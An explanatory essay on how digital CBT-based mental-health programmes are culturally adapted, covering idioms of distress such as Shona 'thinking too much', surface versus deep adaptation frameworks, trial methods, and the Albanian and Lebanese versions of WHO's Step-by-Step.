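# Cultural adaptation of digital mental-health and wellbeing programmes, and what it suggests for AI assistants

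## What these programmes are and why people adapt them

A digital mental-health programme offers psychological self-help or therapy through an app, website, messaging service or chatbot, with or without human help. Most teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Clinicians developed CBT mainly in North America and Britain, and researchers have tested most of its digital versions on people in rich Western countries. Health services and charities now offer the same programmes in places where people may describe distress differently and expect different things to relieve it. Cultural adaptation means systematically changing a programme to fit the language, meanings and circumstances of a group it was not designed for. Researchers disagree about how much needs to change and whether the adapted versions work better. Some critics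 argue that exporting these programmes does harm even when they are well translated.

### A programme from first session to last

The Wellbeing Course, which a team at Macquarie University in Sydney developed for adults with depression or anxiety, is a fairly typical programme. A publicly funded online clinic at the University of Regina offers it across Saskatchewan, Canada. *Patient-Oriented Research to Improve Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Sapkota, Valli and colleagues, 2023) describes how it runs there. A new patient fills in a questionnaire and talks to clinic staff by telephone. Staff direct anyone at high risk of suicide to other services. The rest work through five lessons over about eight weeks, and a therapist writes once a week to answer questions and comment on progress.

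In the first lesson, patients learn about their symptoms and how thoughts, bodily feelings and actions reinforce one another, and they trace this cycle in their own lives. A woman who wakes up tired might think she will be poor company, cancel lunch with a friend, and then take the empty afternoon as proof that nobody wants to see her. In the second lesson, she writes down such thoughts and looks for evidence for and against them. The third lesson covers calming techniques and planning pleasant activities. The fourth adds graded exposure, which means facing a feared situation in small steps, and behavioural activation, which means scheduling rewarding activities and doing them whether or not one feels like it, on the theory that activity improves mood. The last lesson covers relapse prevention, which in programmes of this kind usually means noting one's early warning signs and planning what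 to do when they return.

Other programmes arrange the same parts differently. SilverCloud, a commercial platform that England's National Health Service and at least 20 British universities use, has eight core modules. The trial protocol *A randomized controlled trial of Internet-delivered guided and unguided cognitive behaviour therapy* sets out its exercises in full, including a mood diary, an activity scheduler, lessons on "thinking traps" and a closing "Staying Well Plan". Step-by-Step, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has five half-hour sessions built around an illustrated story about a character who seeks help for depression. *Scalable psychological interventions for Syrian refugees in Europe and the Middle East* reports that WHO removed problem-solving from the programme because the technique proved too complex for an app. Programmes can be guided, with a trained helper in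 regular contact with the user, or unguided, with the user working alone and perhaps receiving automatic reminders.

### What the exercises take for granted

These programmes presuppose a person who inspects their own thoughts, sets their own goals, puts their feelings into words and gets better through their own effort. Kirmayer (2007), in *Psychotherapy and the Cultural Concept of the Person*, argued that explicit talk about the self separates psychotherapy from other forms of symbolic healing, so every school of therapy depends on some culture's idea of what a person is. In *Clinician-Reported Person-Centered Culturally Responsive Practices for Youth with OCD and Anxiety*, therapists at a specialist anxiety clinic reflected that the core techniques of CBT may rest on assumptions about individualism, emotional expression and what counts as functioning well.

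The evidence that these assumptions fail elsewhere is patchier than the theory. *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health* (Qiu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies comparing East Asian and Western adults. The East Asian participants were more inclined to adjust themselves to a situation, and feeling unable to do so was associated with worse mental health among them than among Westerners. Habits that Western clinicians usually treat as harmful, such as holding feelings in or avoiding a problem, had a weaker link with poor mental health in the East Asian groups, and sometimes no link at all. It remained unclear whether East Asians hold their feelings in more often than Westerners. Over half the studies recruited university students, and only 40% checked that their questionnaires measured the same thing in both groups.

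People also differ in what they want from a therapist. In *Pre-treatment consent framing shapes how laypeople evaluate CBT*, people in China and the United States who had never been in therapy rated the elements of an imagined treatment. Chinese participants put more weight on empathy and warm acceptance, while American participants put more weight on CBT techniques and the working partnership with the therapist. If real patients feel the same way, an unguided app would leave out much of what Chinese users value most.

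Some evidence from Saskatchewan points the other way. Sapkota and colleagues read written feedback from more than 250 former patients from Indigenous and other minority backgrounds, and interviewed current ones. Most were satisfied. They asked for more inclusive stories, pictures and wording, but did not ask for changes to the CBT model. However, these patients had all signed up for the course, and people put off by the model itself would probably not have been among them. Minority patients made up only about 10% of the course's users over six years, in a province where they are roughly 31% of the population.

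### Why programmes travel

The main reason is the treatment gap, the difference between the number of people who have a mental disorder and the number who get adequate care for it. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) includes an estimate that only 9% of people with depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. A month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy, was enough to count. In high-income countries 27% of people with depression received this much treatment, while in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia fewer than 3% did. Vigo, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries*, surveyed nearly 57,000 people about a wider range of disorders and found a similar figure, 6.9%, for effective treatment.

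Training clinicians will not close this gap soon. Low-income countries have about 1.1 mental health workers per 100,000 people, against 67.2 in high-income countries. Some governments spend as little as four US cents per person a year on mental health, while rich ones spend up to $65, according to WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). Software is attractive on small budgets because an extra user of an unguided programme costs next to nothing once it is written. But only 27% of people in low-income countries were online in 2024, which limits its reach. *The growing burden of mental health and the role of digital technologies* (Onyango, 2026) reviewed 140 reports from governments, charities and international agencies and found that text-message services and tools used by community health workers reached far more people than anything that needed a smartphone.

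The programmes people adapt are mostly Western in both their ideas and their evidence. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 168 trials, of which 88 took place in Europe, 35 in North America, 29 in Australia, 15 in East and Southeast Asia, and none in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. This slightly overstates the gap, because the review counted only trials that confirmed each diagnosis by interview and used an inactive comparison group. Researchers have tested SilverCloud on students in Colombia and Mexico, for example. Even where studies exist, they often don't mention culture. Of the 80 records in *Digital Health Interventions for Depression and Anxiety in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chau, Lam and colleagues, 2025), 31 discussed cultural adaptation.

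### Surface and deep adaptation

People who adapt these programmes commonly distinguish surface from deep adaptation. The distinction comes from the public-health researcher Ken Resnicow and his colleagues, and *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions* (Naderbagi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to digital work. Surface adaptation changes what is visible, such as language, names, pictures and the channel of delivery. Deep adaptation changes the programme's rationale, goals or exercises to fit how the group understands distress and recovery. It usually starts with interviews to learn what people think causes the trouble, what they expect to help, and which idioms of distress (shared local ways of expressing suffering) they use.

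An invented exercise makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a standard programme contains this piece of behavioural activation:

> Low mood makes us do less, and doing less lowers our mood further. Write down five things you enjoy. Pick one, put it in your diary for this week, and do it even if you don't feel like it. Rate your mood out of ten before and after.

The text comes with an example about Emma, an office worker who books a swim by herself on Thursday. A charity wants to use the exercise in a farming district in another country. For a surface adaptation, its staff record the text as a voice message in the local language. Emma becomes Rupa, who sells vegetables, and the swim becomes an hour alone by the river with the radio. A row of faces replaces the marks out of ten. The reasoning is still that mood depends on how much Rupa does, and that she should pick something for her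 own enjoyment.

For a deep adaptation the staff interview people in the district first. Suppose they hear that the trouble is a heaviness, that it settles on someone who has fallen out of step with her household, and that neighbours know she is recovering when she is back at the shared work. The exercise might then read:

> When the heaviness comes, we pull away from people, and the more we pull away, the heavier it gets. Think of a shared task you have let go, or a relative you have stopped visiting. Choose one small part to take up again this week, and ask someone at home to do it with you. Afterwards, talk about whether the heaviness has lifted and whether things are easier in the house.

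The loop is the same, since withdrawal still makes things worse and Rupa still plans an action and carries it out before she feels like it. But her reason for acting, the aim, the company and the sign of success have changed. Whether it is still the same treatment depends on which part of it lifts mood. If planned action does, both versions should help, but if enjoyment does, an afternoon of shared chores may help Rupa less than the river. Sapkota and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands the active ingredients of psychological treatments, so an adapter cannot be sure which parts are safe to change. They also worry about stereotyping, which is a risk here because household work may be what exhausts Rupa.

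Some adaptations are hard to classify as surface or deep. Naderbagi and colleagues report that when a team adapted Step-by-Step for young adults in China, focus groups advised presenting it as a tool for managing stress or doing better in one's studies, because a mental-health label would put people off. Relabelling the same sessions is a surface change, but if their goal then becomes better exam results, the change is deep.

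### How researchers test a programme

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to the programme or to a comparison group. This makes the groups alike on average, including in mood, motivation and money, so if one group ends up clearly better off, the programme is the likely reason. The effect size, written g or d, expresses the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the comparison group averages 12 points on a depression questionnaire at the end, the programme group averages 9, and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

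Many people do not finish these programmes. Adherence is how much of the programme participants use, while dropout, strictly, means leaving the study, so that researchers no longer know how the person fared. Someone can abandon an app after one session and still answer every questionnaire. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Suppose 100 people get a programme, 40 finish it and improve by 6 points, and 60 give up and improve by 1. The average improvement is 3 points. If the comparison group improved by 2 points, the programme's benefit was 1 point, an effect size of 0.2 with the same standard deviation of 5. An analyst who looked only at the finishers would report 0.8. This matters more for adapted programmes, because an adaptation might help by making the exercises work better or by keeping people from giving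 up, and an intention-to-treat result includes both effects.

A programme's measured effect depends partly on what it is compared with. In 116 of the 168 trials that Harrer and colleagues pooled, the comparison group was a waiting list, meaning people who got nothing until the study was over. For depression, the average effect was 0.62 across all comparisons and 0.41 where the comparison group received its usual care. These figures show how a programme compares with doing without it, but not whether an adapted version works better than the original, since the original might have beaten the waiting list by just as much.

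For that, researchers need a head-to-head trial, which randomly assigns people to the adapted or the standard version of the same programme. Comparing results across separate trials is a poor substitute, as research on human guidance shows. Across all their trials, Harrer and colleagues found that unguided programmes did only 0.05 worse than guided ones, a gap that could easily be chance. In two trials that directly compared both versions of one programme, guidance added 0.27 and 0.48. Separate trials differ in whom they recruit and how, and those differences can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

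Head-to-head trials need many participants because the difference in effect between two versions of a programme is usually smaller than the difference between a programme and no programme. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs about 16 divided by the square of the effect size in people per group. That is about 45 people per group for an effect size of 0.6 and 400 for 0.2. The student trial of SilverCloud, which compares the same modules with and without a human helper, aimed to recruit 720 people.

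People now take the same troubles to general-purpose AI assistants, whose advice on how to live or cope starts from some idea of a good life before the user has said much about their own. Should that idea vary with the user's country, language or culture, or be the same for everyone?

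## What interviews reveal about how people name and explain distress

Many of the questions researchers ask in interviews before a deep adaptation go back to Arthur Kleinman's *Patients and Healers in the Context of Culture* (1980), a study of doctors, healers and patients based largely on fieldwork in Taiwan.

### Explanatory models and idioms of distress

Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, used the term explanatory model for a person's own account of an episode of sickness. Both patients and doctors have these models. A full one covers the cause, how and when the symptoms started, what is going wrong in the body, how the sickness will progress and how to treat it, though patients often have a view on only some of this. Kleinman distinguished explanatory models from general beliefs about health because people form them to cope with a particular episode, so someone who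 believes in ghosts may not blame one for their back pain.

To draw out a patient's explanatory model, Kleinman started with open questions. If those led nowhere, he asked what the patient called the problem, what had caused it and why it had started when it did. He then asked what the sickness did to them, how severe it was, how long they expected it to last, what they feared most about it and what trouble it had caused. Finally, he asked what treatment they thought they should get and what results they hoped for. Patients often replied with a single phrase in the clinic because they feared ridicule, and gave a fuller account at home to a researcher who wasn't involved in their treatment. Even the fuller accounts tended to be vague and changed fairly often.

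*Culture, Illness, and Care* (Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good, 1978) describes a 33-year-old Cantonese-speaking man who came to a Boston hospital after six months of tiredness, dizziness and poor sleep. His doctors found no physical disease and thought he looked depressed. He and his family called his condition "wind" and "not enough blood". He refused talking therapy at first and agreed to see a psychiatrist only after being promised medication. Antidepressants cleared all his symptoms. He thanked the psychiatrist but said that he had never had a mental illness and that the talking had not helped. He thought the pills perhaps worked against wind, and that his Chinese herbs might deserve some of the credit.

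This man nearly left treatment because of the mismatch, but bargaining over the terms kept him in it. He recovered without accepting his doctors' explanation. Kleinman proposed a rough score for the distance between two models, with 0 to 2 points for disagreement on each of the five topics. Blaming a ghost rather than an infection scores 2, and blaming a virus rather than a bacterium scores 1. This man's score would have been almost the same after he recovered. A pill can work for someone who has his own theory of why it works, but this is harder with a CBT programme, because the first lesson usually teaches the programme's own theory.

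In *Idioms of distress* (1981), the anthropologist Mark Nichter wrote about Havik Brahmin women in South India, who had few people to confide in outside the household. Bodily complaints were an important way for them to let others know that something was wrong, and some turned to less usual ways when these got no response. An idiom of distress can therefore be a phrase, a pain or a change in behaviour that others in the group know how to interpret.

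The American Psychiatric Association joined the two ideas in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013). As Gary, Richey and colleagues note in *Culture-bound Syndromes*, DSM-5 replaced the earlier label "culture-bound syndromes" with "cultural concepts of distress". The new term covers idioms, explanations of what causes distress, and syndromes, meaning clusters of symptoms that tend to occur together in a particular group. The 2022 text revision, DSM-5-TR, kept this scheme. A single word can belong under all three headings. The manual's own example is the English word "depression", which is the name of a disorder, a common way of saying that one feels low, and something people cite as the cause of their other troubles.

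### "Thinking too much" in Zimbabwe

*Kufungisisa* means "thinking too much" in Shona, the most widely spoken language in Zimbabwe. In *The Phenomenology and Explanatory Models of Common Mental Disorder*, Patel and colleagues (1995) interviewed 110 people in Harare. Four traditional healers and nurses at three clinics had selected them from their own clients as likely to have a common mental disorder, roughly depression or anxiety. The team used questions modelled on Kleinman's alongside a standard psychiatric interview. Most patients had come in with bodily symptoms, but few denied that the mind or soul was the source of their illness. Many gave spiritual causes, especially those the healers had selected.

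DSM-5 lists *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much", as both an idiom of distress and an explanation for it. A woman might say that her heart hurts because she thinks too much, giving the thinking as the cause. Or she might complain of thinking too much, and her listeners would understand that she has trouble with money or her marriage.

The Shona term *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", overlaps with worry and rumination, which CBT already treats, so a Shona programme could open with the term and keep most of its exercises. More than 100 studies, in places including Haiti, Liberia, Cambodia and Nepal, record similar phrases. But if a woman thinks too much because she cannot feed her children, an exercise on testing her thoughts may seem irrelevant to her. For *'Opening up the mind'* (2016), Abas, Bowers and colleagues interviewed six patients and six staff of the Friendship Bench, a counselling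 service at clinics in Harare, and held five group discussions with its health workers. They reported that people with depression there very commonly present a problem in their lives rather than sadness or anxiety, and they thought this was part of why problem-solving therapy suited them.

### Fate and endurance among Albanian speakers in Switzerland

*Kufungisisa* does not imply that the suffering has to continue. *A Point in the Heart* (Shala, Morina and colleagues, 2019) found less convenient beliefs in interviews with 20 Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland. The researchers used the Barts Explanatory Model Inventory, which has 12 open questions about a person's cultural identity, their symptoms and what they call them, the causes, the course, and what might help. They then sorted the answers by theme and mapped the links between the concepts.

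*Cultural adaptation of Hap-pas-Hapi* (Shala, Morina and colleagues, 2020) lists five words that came up repeatedly in interviews: *vuajtje* (suffering), *brengë* (concern), *mërzi* (sorrow), *nervozë* (tension or anger) and *frikë* (fear). People described these states as links in a chain and did not separate a symptom from its cause. *Vuajtje* could imply the hardships of life after migrating, and *mërzi* could mean that the speaker was homesick or had lost someone they loved.

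Participants regarded suffering as a normal part of life that came from God or fate (*fati*) and had to be borne with *durim* (patience or endurance). They trusted doctors with physical illness but had little faith in psychotherapy. They greatly valued support from other people, yet most said they dealt with emotional troubles alone to avoid burdening the family.

Someone who thinks this way would read on the opening page of a standard programme that they may have an illness called depression and that they can recover by practising some skills. They would have to accept that the trouble is an illness, that it can end, and that their own effort can end it. Better wording of the exercises will not help much if they have already stopped reading. Some might even feel that trying to be rid of the burden shows a lack of patience. An adapter could instead present the exercises as ways to carry the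 burden with more strength, or for the sake of the family, which seems closer to *durim* than a promise of cure. It would still be unclear whether people would do the exercises.

The younger generation complicates this. In *Cultural concepts of distress among Albanian young adults living in Switzerland*, Pnishi, Shala and colleagues (2024) put the same questions, in German, to 13 second-generation Albanian speakers aged 19 to 35. These participants described their trouble as stress, pressure, sadness or fear of the future. They mostly assumed that problems had solutions, and only a minority mentioned endurance. But family was still central to their accounts. They translated letters and ran the household budget for parents who spoke little German, and they dreaded disappointing them. One 24-year-old architect had seen a therapist who spent a long time on how she could move out of her parents'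 home, which she did not want to do. An app would have misjudged her if it had opened with talk of fate, or if it had taken her use of the word "stress" as a sign that she wanted independence.

### Questionnaires and the symptoms they leave out

Researchers need questionnaires to tell whether a programme works, and a questionnaire has cross-cultural validity only if the same score means the same thing in each group. Translation does not guarantee this. For example, if an Albanian version used *mërzi* for "sadness", it might also measure a good deal of homesickness. Most of the studies that Qiu and colleagues reviewed did not test for such differences.

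A translated questionnaire can also leave out symptoms that matter locally. The usual depression questionnaires follow the DSM's diagnostic criteria. Haroz and colleagues (2017), in *How Is Depression Experienced Around the World?*, reviewed 138 qualitative studies covering 77 nationalities and ethnic groups and counted the features people described. Seven of the 15 most frequent were DSM criteria for major depression. Loneliness, crying, anger and general pain were also common, though none is a criterion in its own right, while trouble concentrating, which is a criterion, came up rarely. These counts are not rates of symptoms, because they depend on what interviewers asked and which groups researchers studied, but they are a fair reason to doubt that the standard list is complete.

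Weaver's *Tension Among Women in North India* describes a condition that women in cities there call "tension", which involves sudden anger, irritation, brooding and sleeplessness and often follows conflict at home. If a programme ended most of the angry outbursts but didn't change the women's sleep or mood, a questionnaire that covers sleep but not anger would show no improvement.

In Harare, Patel and colleagues built the Shona Symptom Questionnaire from complaints they had collected from local patients, instead of translating a foreign questionnaire. It has 14 yes-or-no questions about the past week. The first is about thinking too much, and others cover stomach ache, bad dreams and work falling behind. Health workers on the Friendship Bench use it to decide who needs therapy. One health worker told Abas and colleagues that the questionnaire helped her see how a person was coping, since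 some could no longer even take their dishes outside.

*Validation of Screening Tools for Depression and Anxiety Disorders in a Primary Care Population with High HIV Prevalence in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda and colleagues, 2016) compared the local questionnaire and a Shona version of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale developed in the United States, with a diagnostic interview. The two questionnaires did about equally well, each identifying roughly 85% of the patients with a diagnosis and correctly clearing around 70% of those without one. Translation evidently lost little if the aim was to find people who meet DSM criteria. However, the interview was itself based on the DSM. A woman whose *kufungisisa* was making her life miserable but who did not meet the criteria would have counted as a false alarm, so the study could not show whether the local questionnaire was better at finding people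 like her.

### What interviews leave open

Twenty interviews can show that a belief exists and how its parts fit together, but researchers need surveys to find out how many people hold it. One survey of patients with back pain in Switzerland makes the Albanian findings look less distinctive. *Causal Attribution and Coping Maxims Differences between Immigrants and Non-Immigrants* reports average scores for 138 Albanian speakers, 196 Serbian speakers and 161 Swiss. On a scale measuring resignation to the condition, the Albanian speakers averaged 2.84 and the Swiss 2.01, which fits the interviews. But the Serbian speakers averaged nearly the same as the Albanian speakers, at 2.78. Resignation may have more to do with being an immigrant, or with the jobs immigrants get, than with Albanian ideas of fate.

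The Albanian speakers also scored higher than the Swiss on aspiring to improvement, at 2.64 against 1.98. Endurance and hope can evidently coexist in one group, and perhaps in one person, so it would be a mistake to read *durim* as giving up. However, the Albanian speakers scored above the Swiss on all eight scales, so some of the gap may reflect a greater readiness to agree with questionnaire statements. The scores also concern back pain and may not apply to depression.

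Other interviewers have heard similar views from people with no connection to Albania. One Afghan-born woman in *An Explanatory Framework for Understanding Mental Health Needs of Afghan Refugees* said suffering was just part of life, like eating and sleeping. Heim, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme*, point to similar beliefs among Turkish immigrants in Germany. Someone adapting a programme might reasonably prepare for this view wherever users have lived through war, poverty or migration, rather than tie it to particular nationalities.

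Interviews are also a poor guide to whether a belief will last. Most researchers speak to each participant only once, but Kleinman thought explanatory models typically change. *The voices not heard*, a paper on interviews with asylum seekers, likewise treats them as varying over time and between clinical encounters, and says migration can change them. Someone might attribute her distress to fate in the month her father dies and to her boss a year later.

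Interviews also cannot show whether people get better when a programme matches their beliefs; that takes a trial. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, wrote that robust evaluation research did not support the large claims then being made about culturally competent care. Users may like a programme that uses their own terms for distress and still improve no more than they would have with a plain translation.

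### Do lists of concepts freeze living cultures?

Anthropologists object that a manual pairing a word with a people encourages stereotypes, such as that the Shona think too much and Albanians endure. Kleinman and Benson call such stereotyping dangerous, and they complain that clinicians treat a patient's explanatory model like a blood-pressure reading, writing it down and ending the conversation there. They describe a Mexican father in California, HIV-positive like his four-year-old son, who kept missing the boy's appointments. His clinicians blamed a very different cultural understanding of the disease. He understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, but he was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late-night shifts and had no time to come in as often as the doctors wanted.

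Kleinman and Benson would keep the questions but stop treating the answers as facts about a group. They say a clinician should ask "What do you call this problem?" and never what Mexicans call it. They describe a graduate student from Beijing who dropped out of treatment in the United States because her clinicians used the terms "anxiety disorder" and "depressive disorder". Her cousin was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the family stigma was so strong that she could not think of herself in those terms. She pointed out that people in China would call her condition neurasthenia or a stress-related condition, and her clinicians got back in touch with her using that label. Kleinman and Benson add that many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression, so the next student might find "neurasthenia" odd.

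I find no fault with this as advice to a doctor, who can ask and then change course.

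## How a programme is adapted, step by step

The writers of an app have to choose the wording, the examples and the order of the exercises before anyone opens it, for users they will never meet. Psychologists have published more than a dozen frameworks for making these choices. Some list the parts of a treatment that may need changing, and others set out a procedure for finding out which parts do.

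### What to change

The first detailed list was the Ecological Validity Model, which the psychologist Guillermo Bernal and colleagues published in 1995, drawing on their work with Latino patients in the United States. Its eight elements are language, persons (the relationship between patient and therapist, and whether they share a background), metaphors, content (values and customs), concepts (how the treatment explains the illness), goals, methods, and context (such as money troubles or a history of migration). In the invented exercise about Rupa, the vegetable seller, the deep version changed at least the concepts and the goals.

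Heim and Kohrt (2019), in *Cultural Adaptation of Scalable Psychological Interventions*, summarised earlier criticisms of this list. The elements overlap, since it is hard to change a metaphor without changing the language. Bernal's group wrote the list for face-to-face therapy, and an unguided app has no therapist to match with the patient. Adapters can also work through the easy elements and leave the rest. *A systematic review culturally adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CaCBT) for Arabic-speaking populations* sorted past changes by Bernal's elements and found that language came up most often, in 11 studies, while few studies dealt explicitly with goals.

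Resnicow's two levels, surface and deep, are easier to remember but don't specify what "deep" means in a course of therapy, because Resnicow's group was writing about health promotion in general. In 2017 Joyce Chu and Amy Leino distinguished between core components, which in theory produce the improvement, and peripheral components, which make the treatment practical and acceptable. All the studies they reviewed had changed something peripheral, 60% had added a core component, and only 11% had modified an existing one.

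Spanhel, Balci and colleagues (2021) compiled a longer list for internet programmes in *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders*. They reviewed 55 articles on 42 adapted programmes and sorted what the teams had done into 17 components. Ten concern content: characters, activities, surroundings and burdens, values, translation, simpler or more familiar wording, metaphors and symbols, ideas about mental illness, treatment goals and treatment methods. Four concern form: structure, ease of use, visual design and human guidance. The last three are how the team gathered information, whom it involved and whether it followed a framework. One team replaced walking the dog and having a cocktail with praying, and another replaced a lecturing expert with a grandmother in her living room. Teams changed the characters (35 of the 42 programmes) and their surroundings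 and burdens (36) far more often than the goals of treatment (23).

### How to decide

Manuel Barrera and Felipe Castro set out a sequence that most later procedures resemble. The team gathers information from published research and interviews, drafts a version, tries it on a few people and refines it, and a full trial can follow. *A framework for culturally adapting mental mHealth apps* (Alnaghaimshi, Proeve and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three tests they proposed for whether a change is justified. The first is whether people in the new group join the programme and take part. The second is whether the programme changes the thing it is meant to work through, which for behavioural activation is how much people do. The third is whether that change relieves their distress. New wording may be enough if people don't join, but if they do more and feel no better, the theory behind the exercise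 has failed for them.

The Southampton framework adapts CBT in a similar sequence. *Development of Southampton Adaptation Framework for CBT (SAF-CBT)* (Naeem, Ayub and colleagues, 2009) first described it for use in non-Western cultures, and *Cultural adaptation of cognitive–behavioural therapy* (Naeem, Phiri and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account. Researchers consult published work and experts, then interview patients, carers, mental-health professionals and community leaders. They turn the answers into guidelines, use these to adapt a standard CBT manual, translate it, and field-test it before a pilot and a larger trial. The guidelines cover awareness of the culture and its health system, assessing and engaging patients, and adjusting techniques. For example, CBT often includes practice in being assertive, which may be inappropriate towards elders in a patriarchal family, so therapists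 teach an "apology technique", in which the patient apologises at length and asks permission to disagree.

*Feasibility and Acceptability of Online Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* shows how much consultation an adaptation can involve. To adapt the therapy for Canadians of South Asian origin, the researchers spoke to 13 patients, 9 relatives, 10 professionals and 10 community leaders, and held two consensus meetings.

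In Heim and Kohrt's framework, a team starts with local concepts of distress, then chooses the treatment components, and only then settles the delivery format, pictures and wording. Following this order could lead a team to drop a programme's central technique. Alnaghaimshi and colleagues add religion and the design of the app itself, which they think earlier frameworks neglected, but nobody has yet tested their version.

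| Framework | Made for | What to change | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal and colleagues, 1995 | Face-to-face therapy | Eight elements | Not covered |
| Resnicow and colleagues, 1999 | Health promotion | Surface and deep structure | Not covered |
| Barrera and Castro | Psychological programmes | Whatever fails one of three tests | Gather, draft, pilot, refine |
| Southampton, 2009 | CBT | Three areas | Interviews, guidelines, field test, trial |
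| Heim and Kohrt, 2019 | Self-help and brief programmes run by lay helpers | Concepts of distress, components, delivery | Start from concepts of distress |
| Spanhel and colleagues, 2021 | Internet programmes | 14 components of content and form | Three components of procedure |
| Alnaghaimshi and colleagues, 2026 | Mental-health apps | Therapy, tools, messages, interface | Design workshops with users |

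### From interviews to an Albanian app

The team behind Hap-pas-Hapi, the Albanian version of WHO's Step-by-Step, followed Heim and Kohrt's order. Their interviews found that people saw suffering as something sent by fate that must be endured. A translator in Pristina then turned the English story into Albanian, and two mental-health professionals checked it. In July 2018, three groups in Zurich read the whole story aloud and found it too long, too generic and badly translated. Meanwhile, the researchers searched for earlier attempts to deal with belief in fate and found only one, an online programme for Turkish immigrants in Germany, whose developers shared their material.

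Shala and colleagues then drafted the new parts and showed them to seven more groups in Zurich and Berlin. In total, the ten groups had 42 members and produced 417 pages of transcript. About 25 members ranked the symptoms and causes that mattered most, and eight people tried the finished app while thinking aloud. The team numbered every proposed change on a shared sheet and graded the evidence for it from strong (more than three groups agreed) to weak (one person suggested it). Some of the hardest decisions were about single words. For example, *trishtim* means sadness in Albania but shock or fright in Kosovo, so the team used *mërzi* instead.

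In the deep version, nearly all the changes come at the start. A character describes a chain of symptoms in which tiredness and sadness made each other worse. The user picks her own symptoms from a list that includes *mërzi*, or types in others, then does the same for causes, which include fate. An illustrated doctor explains that causes and symptoms are different. The character admits she had expected to endure the situation for ever, and quotes a proverb that endurance has its limits. The user then writes down what makes her feel better and worse, and the app shows the symptoms, causes and activities in one diagram.

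The goal-setting task comes next. The doctor mentions consequences such as quarrels at home, and the user sets goals for family, household, work and leisure. The example is Drita, a married mother of two who wants to be there for her family, meet her friends for coffee and do sport with them again. The user can also name someone she trusts to share the programme with.

All the CBT techniques stayed the same, and the later sessions hardly changed. The team used local beliefs mainly as a starting point. For example, someone who blames fate for her symptoms learns a few screens later that she can still do something about them. This is a milder change than the one in Rupa's exercise, where the local idea of recovery became the aim.

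The surface version had the translated story and pictures but not the model-building exercise or the goal-setting task. The translators also used idioms from the interviews where a literal translation made no sense, which may have made the two versions slightly more alike. Heim and colleagues later compared the two versions, but too many participants dropped out for the comparison to show which worked better.

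### Reading the Lebanese version aloud

The team in Lebanon held a community read-through without first studying local concepts, as Abi Ramia, Harper Shehadeh and colleagues (2018) describe in *Community cognitive interviewing to inform local adaptations of an e-mental health intervention*. The method comes from questionnaire design, where researchers ask people to think aloud as they answer, to find badly worded questions. Staff showed the illustrated story on a screen and read it aloud to Lebanese, Syrian and Palestinian groups at health centres, stopping to ask people to summarise what they had just heard. The team held eight group discussions and 11 individual interviews.

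This revealed problems that a desk review would have missed. Some listeners concluded that a headache meant they had depression, and others thought the tea and coffee in the story were the treatment. A hand gesture against an orange background looked like the sign of a political party. The Arabic word for "satisfaction" had a sexual meaning for some religious groups. Syrian participants said that most Syrian women could not go out for a walk alone, as the heroine did.

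The most interesting objection was to a diagram called the "tired cycle", which showed the usual loop of low mood and inactivity. Men found the lethargy and crying exaggerated. People said that depressed people in Lebanon kept working and doing their duties while feeling angry, sad or irritable, and gave up only the things they enjoyed. The team renamed it the "sadness and withdrawal cycle" and redrew the character as someone who carries on with daily tasks in a low mood. So a read-through can lead to changes in a programme's rationale, even though Shala and colleagues class most of the Lebanese changes as surface ones. The read-through could not explain why people kept working, and Abi Ramia and colleagues were unsure whether this reflected a local concept of depression or people being too poor to stop.

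Nine representatives of the organisations running the project met for two days and chose the changes by majority vote, weighing cost and feasibility as well as relevance. None of them was Syrian or Palestinian. For ethical reasons, the researchers also excluded people with mental disorders, so the groups could judge whether the story was believable and inoffensive but not whether it would help someone who was ill.

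The new version was about 30% shorter. Harper Shehadeh and colleagues (2020) report in *Step-by-Step, an E-Mental Health Intervention for Depression* that 74 of the 129 people who signed up for the pilot started the first session, and 26 completed the final questionnaires. Users still called the story long and repetitive, and younger ones could not identify with married characters who had children. Participants in the read-through had already said that people without a spouse or children would feel the programme was not for them. After the pilot, the developers built a phone app and hired a writer, who added storylines for unmarried characters.

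### How much can change before it is a different treatment?

Adapters call this the tension between fidelity, which means keeping to the treatment that researchers tested, and fit, which means suiting the people who will now use it. Naeem and colleagues would let adapters adjust how therapists deliver CBT as long as the changes do not compromise its theory. But it is hard to say which parts of a treatment its theory covers. Chu and Leino counted psychoeducation, meaning the explanation of the problem and the treatment, as peripheral. Heim and Kohrt think it may be core, because therapies may work less through their particular techniques than through things they share, such as hope, a good relationship and a convincing explanation.

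One example is a version of CBT that Devon Hinton and colleagues developed for Cambodian survivors of the Khmer Rouge. Many of these patients attribute their dizziness and anxiety to *khyâl*, a wind-like substance that they believe has stopped flowing properly through the body. The treatment consists largely of facing difficult emotions, meditating and stretching. Therapists use these exercises with other patients too, but here they present them as a remedy for *khyâl*. This is a superficial change if patients recover because of the exercises, but a fundamental one if they recover because they are given an explanation they believe.

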